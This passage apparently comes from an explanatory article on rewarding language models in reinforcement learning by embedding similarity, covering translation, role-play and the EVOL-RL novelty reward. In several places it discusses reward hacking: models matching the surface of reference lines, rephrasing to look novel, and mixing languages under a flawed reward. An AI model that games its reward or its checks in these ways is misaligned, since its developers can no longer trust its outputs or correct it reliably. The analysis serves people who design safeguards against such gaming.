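The reward-trained translator also kept more of its ability to read Chinese than the supervised model did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding meaning instead of exact wording and to limits on how far GRPO changes the model. But the supervised model trained for three passes over the data instead of one, with a learning rate 40 times as high. These training settings may explain much of the difference, regardless of the reward.

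Several conditions favored the embedding reward. The researchers had adapted their encoder to matched Chinese and Tibetan sentences, which were translations of each other and not just texts on the same topic. They also checked on a small set of sentence pairs that its scores rose with similarity of meaning. Finally, a translation has to convey what a specific source text says, which leaves less room for a response that is on topic but wrong.

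### BERTScore as one reward among four

In a system for role-playing film characters, BERTScore was one of several rewards, and its own contribution is unclear. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to watch a clip, describe it, reason about it and then speak the character's next line. Its four rewards were for:

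- following the output format
- the BERTScore between its line and the reference line
- the match between its description and the video frames
- how much its description and reasoning raised the probability that another model gave to the reference line

The trained system averaged 73.1 on three qualities rated by GPT-5-mini, compared with 69.8 after supervised training alone. Without the probability reward, the average was 69.9, so the other three rewards, including BERTScore, added almost nothing to supervised training on their own. There was no run with only BERTScore removed, so it may still have helped in combination with the probability reward.

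Giving BERTScore more weight made the results worse. With all four weights at 1.0, the rating for staying in character while reacting to the scene was 70.5. Raising BERTScore's weight to 1.2 lowered it to 67.3, and the other two ratings also fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model began to match the surface of the reference line. That would be a large effect for such a small change in weight, and some of the difference may be chance because the main results come from a single training run.

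### Rewarding responses for being different

Penalizing cosine similarity can also be useful. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems without the correct answers. The usual approach samples several solutions and rewards those that reach the most common answer. Over time the solutions become more alike, and if the most common answer is wrong, the model becomes less likely to find the right one.

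Their method, EVOL-RL, gives extra credit for unusual reasoning. It embeds each solution's reasoning and computes

novelty = 1 − (0.5 × average similarity + 0.5 × highest similarity)

The average similarity covers only solutions on the same side of the vote, while the highest similarity covers all other solutions. A near-copy with an average similarity of 0.90 and a highest similarity of 0.98 has a novelty of 0.06. A solution with values of 0.70 and 0.80 has a novelty of 0.25. The method then rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 within each side.

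The majority vote always takes priority over novelty. Solutions with the most common answer score between 0.5 and 1, depending on novelty, and the rest score between −1 and −0.5.

After training on 500 problems with the novelty reward, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 43.2% of the problems in AIME24, a 2024 competition, at least once in 16 attempts. Without the reward, it solved 27.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about five problems. When the model trained on the competition problems themselves, the difference was smaller: 40.9% with the reward and 35.6% without it.

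Since embeddings are sensitive to wording, the model could have scored as novel by rephrasing the same approach. A large language model checked for this by comparing pairs of correct solutions. It found different mathematical approaches in 22.2% of pairs after training, up from 11.1% before. There were only 51 and 25 pairs, and the increase reflects the whole training method, which also includes other measures to keep solutions varied. Still, it suggests at least some of the variety was real.

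EVOL-RL uses cosine similarity only to divide credit among solutions that the vote has already grouped. This is an easier task than an oversight check, where the cosine would be used to judge whether a solution is right.

### Safeguards and how well they work

All the successful systems combined similarity with another signal, but they did so in different ways. Xu and colleagues' prompt check works as a gate, because a document that fails it gets nothing. The Tibetan system adds a bonus for using the right language:

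reward = 1.5 × rescaled cosine + 1.0 × language check

The language check is 1 if the output is in one script and 0 if it mixes languages. Zhang and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but a high cosine can compensate for failing it. If the cosine threshold is 0.5, a mixed-language output with a cosine of 0.9 gets 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.20, while an output entirely in the right language with a cosine of 0.55 gets 0.15 + 1 = 1.15. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would prevent this by giving every mixed-language output a score of 0.

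Even as a bonus, the language check had a large effect. Before this stage of training, the model's average cosine was 0.559. Training with a reward that combined BLEU and the embedding score raised it to 0.618 with the check and lowered it to 0.231 without it. Without the check, the model started mixing Tibetan and Chinese, which the researchers describe as a form of reward hacking. But successful hacking would have raised the cosine, so it seems more likely that training broke down. The researchers didn't test the embedding reward alone, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to it.

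The same system ignores small differences among poor outputs by giving a reward of 0 to any cosine at or below the level reached in the first stage of training. Higher values are rescaled, with a maximum of 1. This threshold could keep GRPO from amplifying noise among bad translations, but the researchers report no comparison with and without it.

The LLM judges in the critique study earned no similarity reward if their verdict was wrong. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks with this rule and 62.8% without it. However, the seven individual results with the rule average 63.4%, so the benefit is 0.6 percentage points, not 2.0. Accuracy was slightly higher without the rule on two of the benchmarks. Without the rule, the critique reward also stalled or declined late in training, so the rule may matter more in longer runs.

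A scorer can also become outdated as the model changes. Most of the data in the critique study had no human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the similarity reward. This second model became less accurate when they left it fixed during training, but stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new outputs with human critiques. The encoder in the Tibetan system stayed fixed throughout training, so a similar decline could have gone unnoticed.

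The standard precaution against gaming in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In early experiments for DP-RFT, Xu and colleagues found that a larger penalty didn't solve the problem and made the model learn less from the private documents. The penalty slows all change, including useful change.

For the honey question, a developer could adapt the rule about wrong verdicts. Any reply that recommends honey for the baby would get no reward, however closely its wording matched INSPQ's advice, and similarity to that advice would only rank the replies that warn against honey. A reply that explains the risk of botulism could then get more reward than a bare "no". The developer would need a label or a reliable judge for the verdict, since the embedding provides neither.
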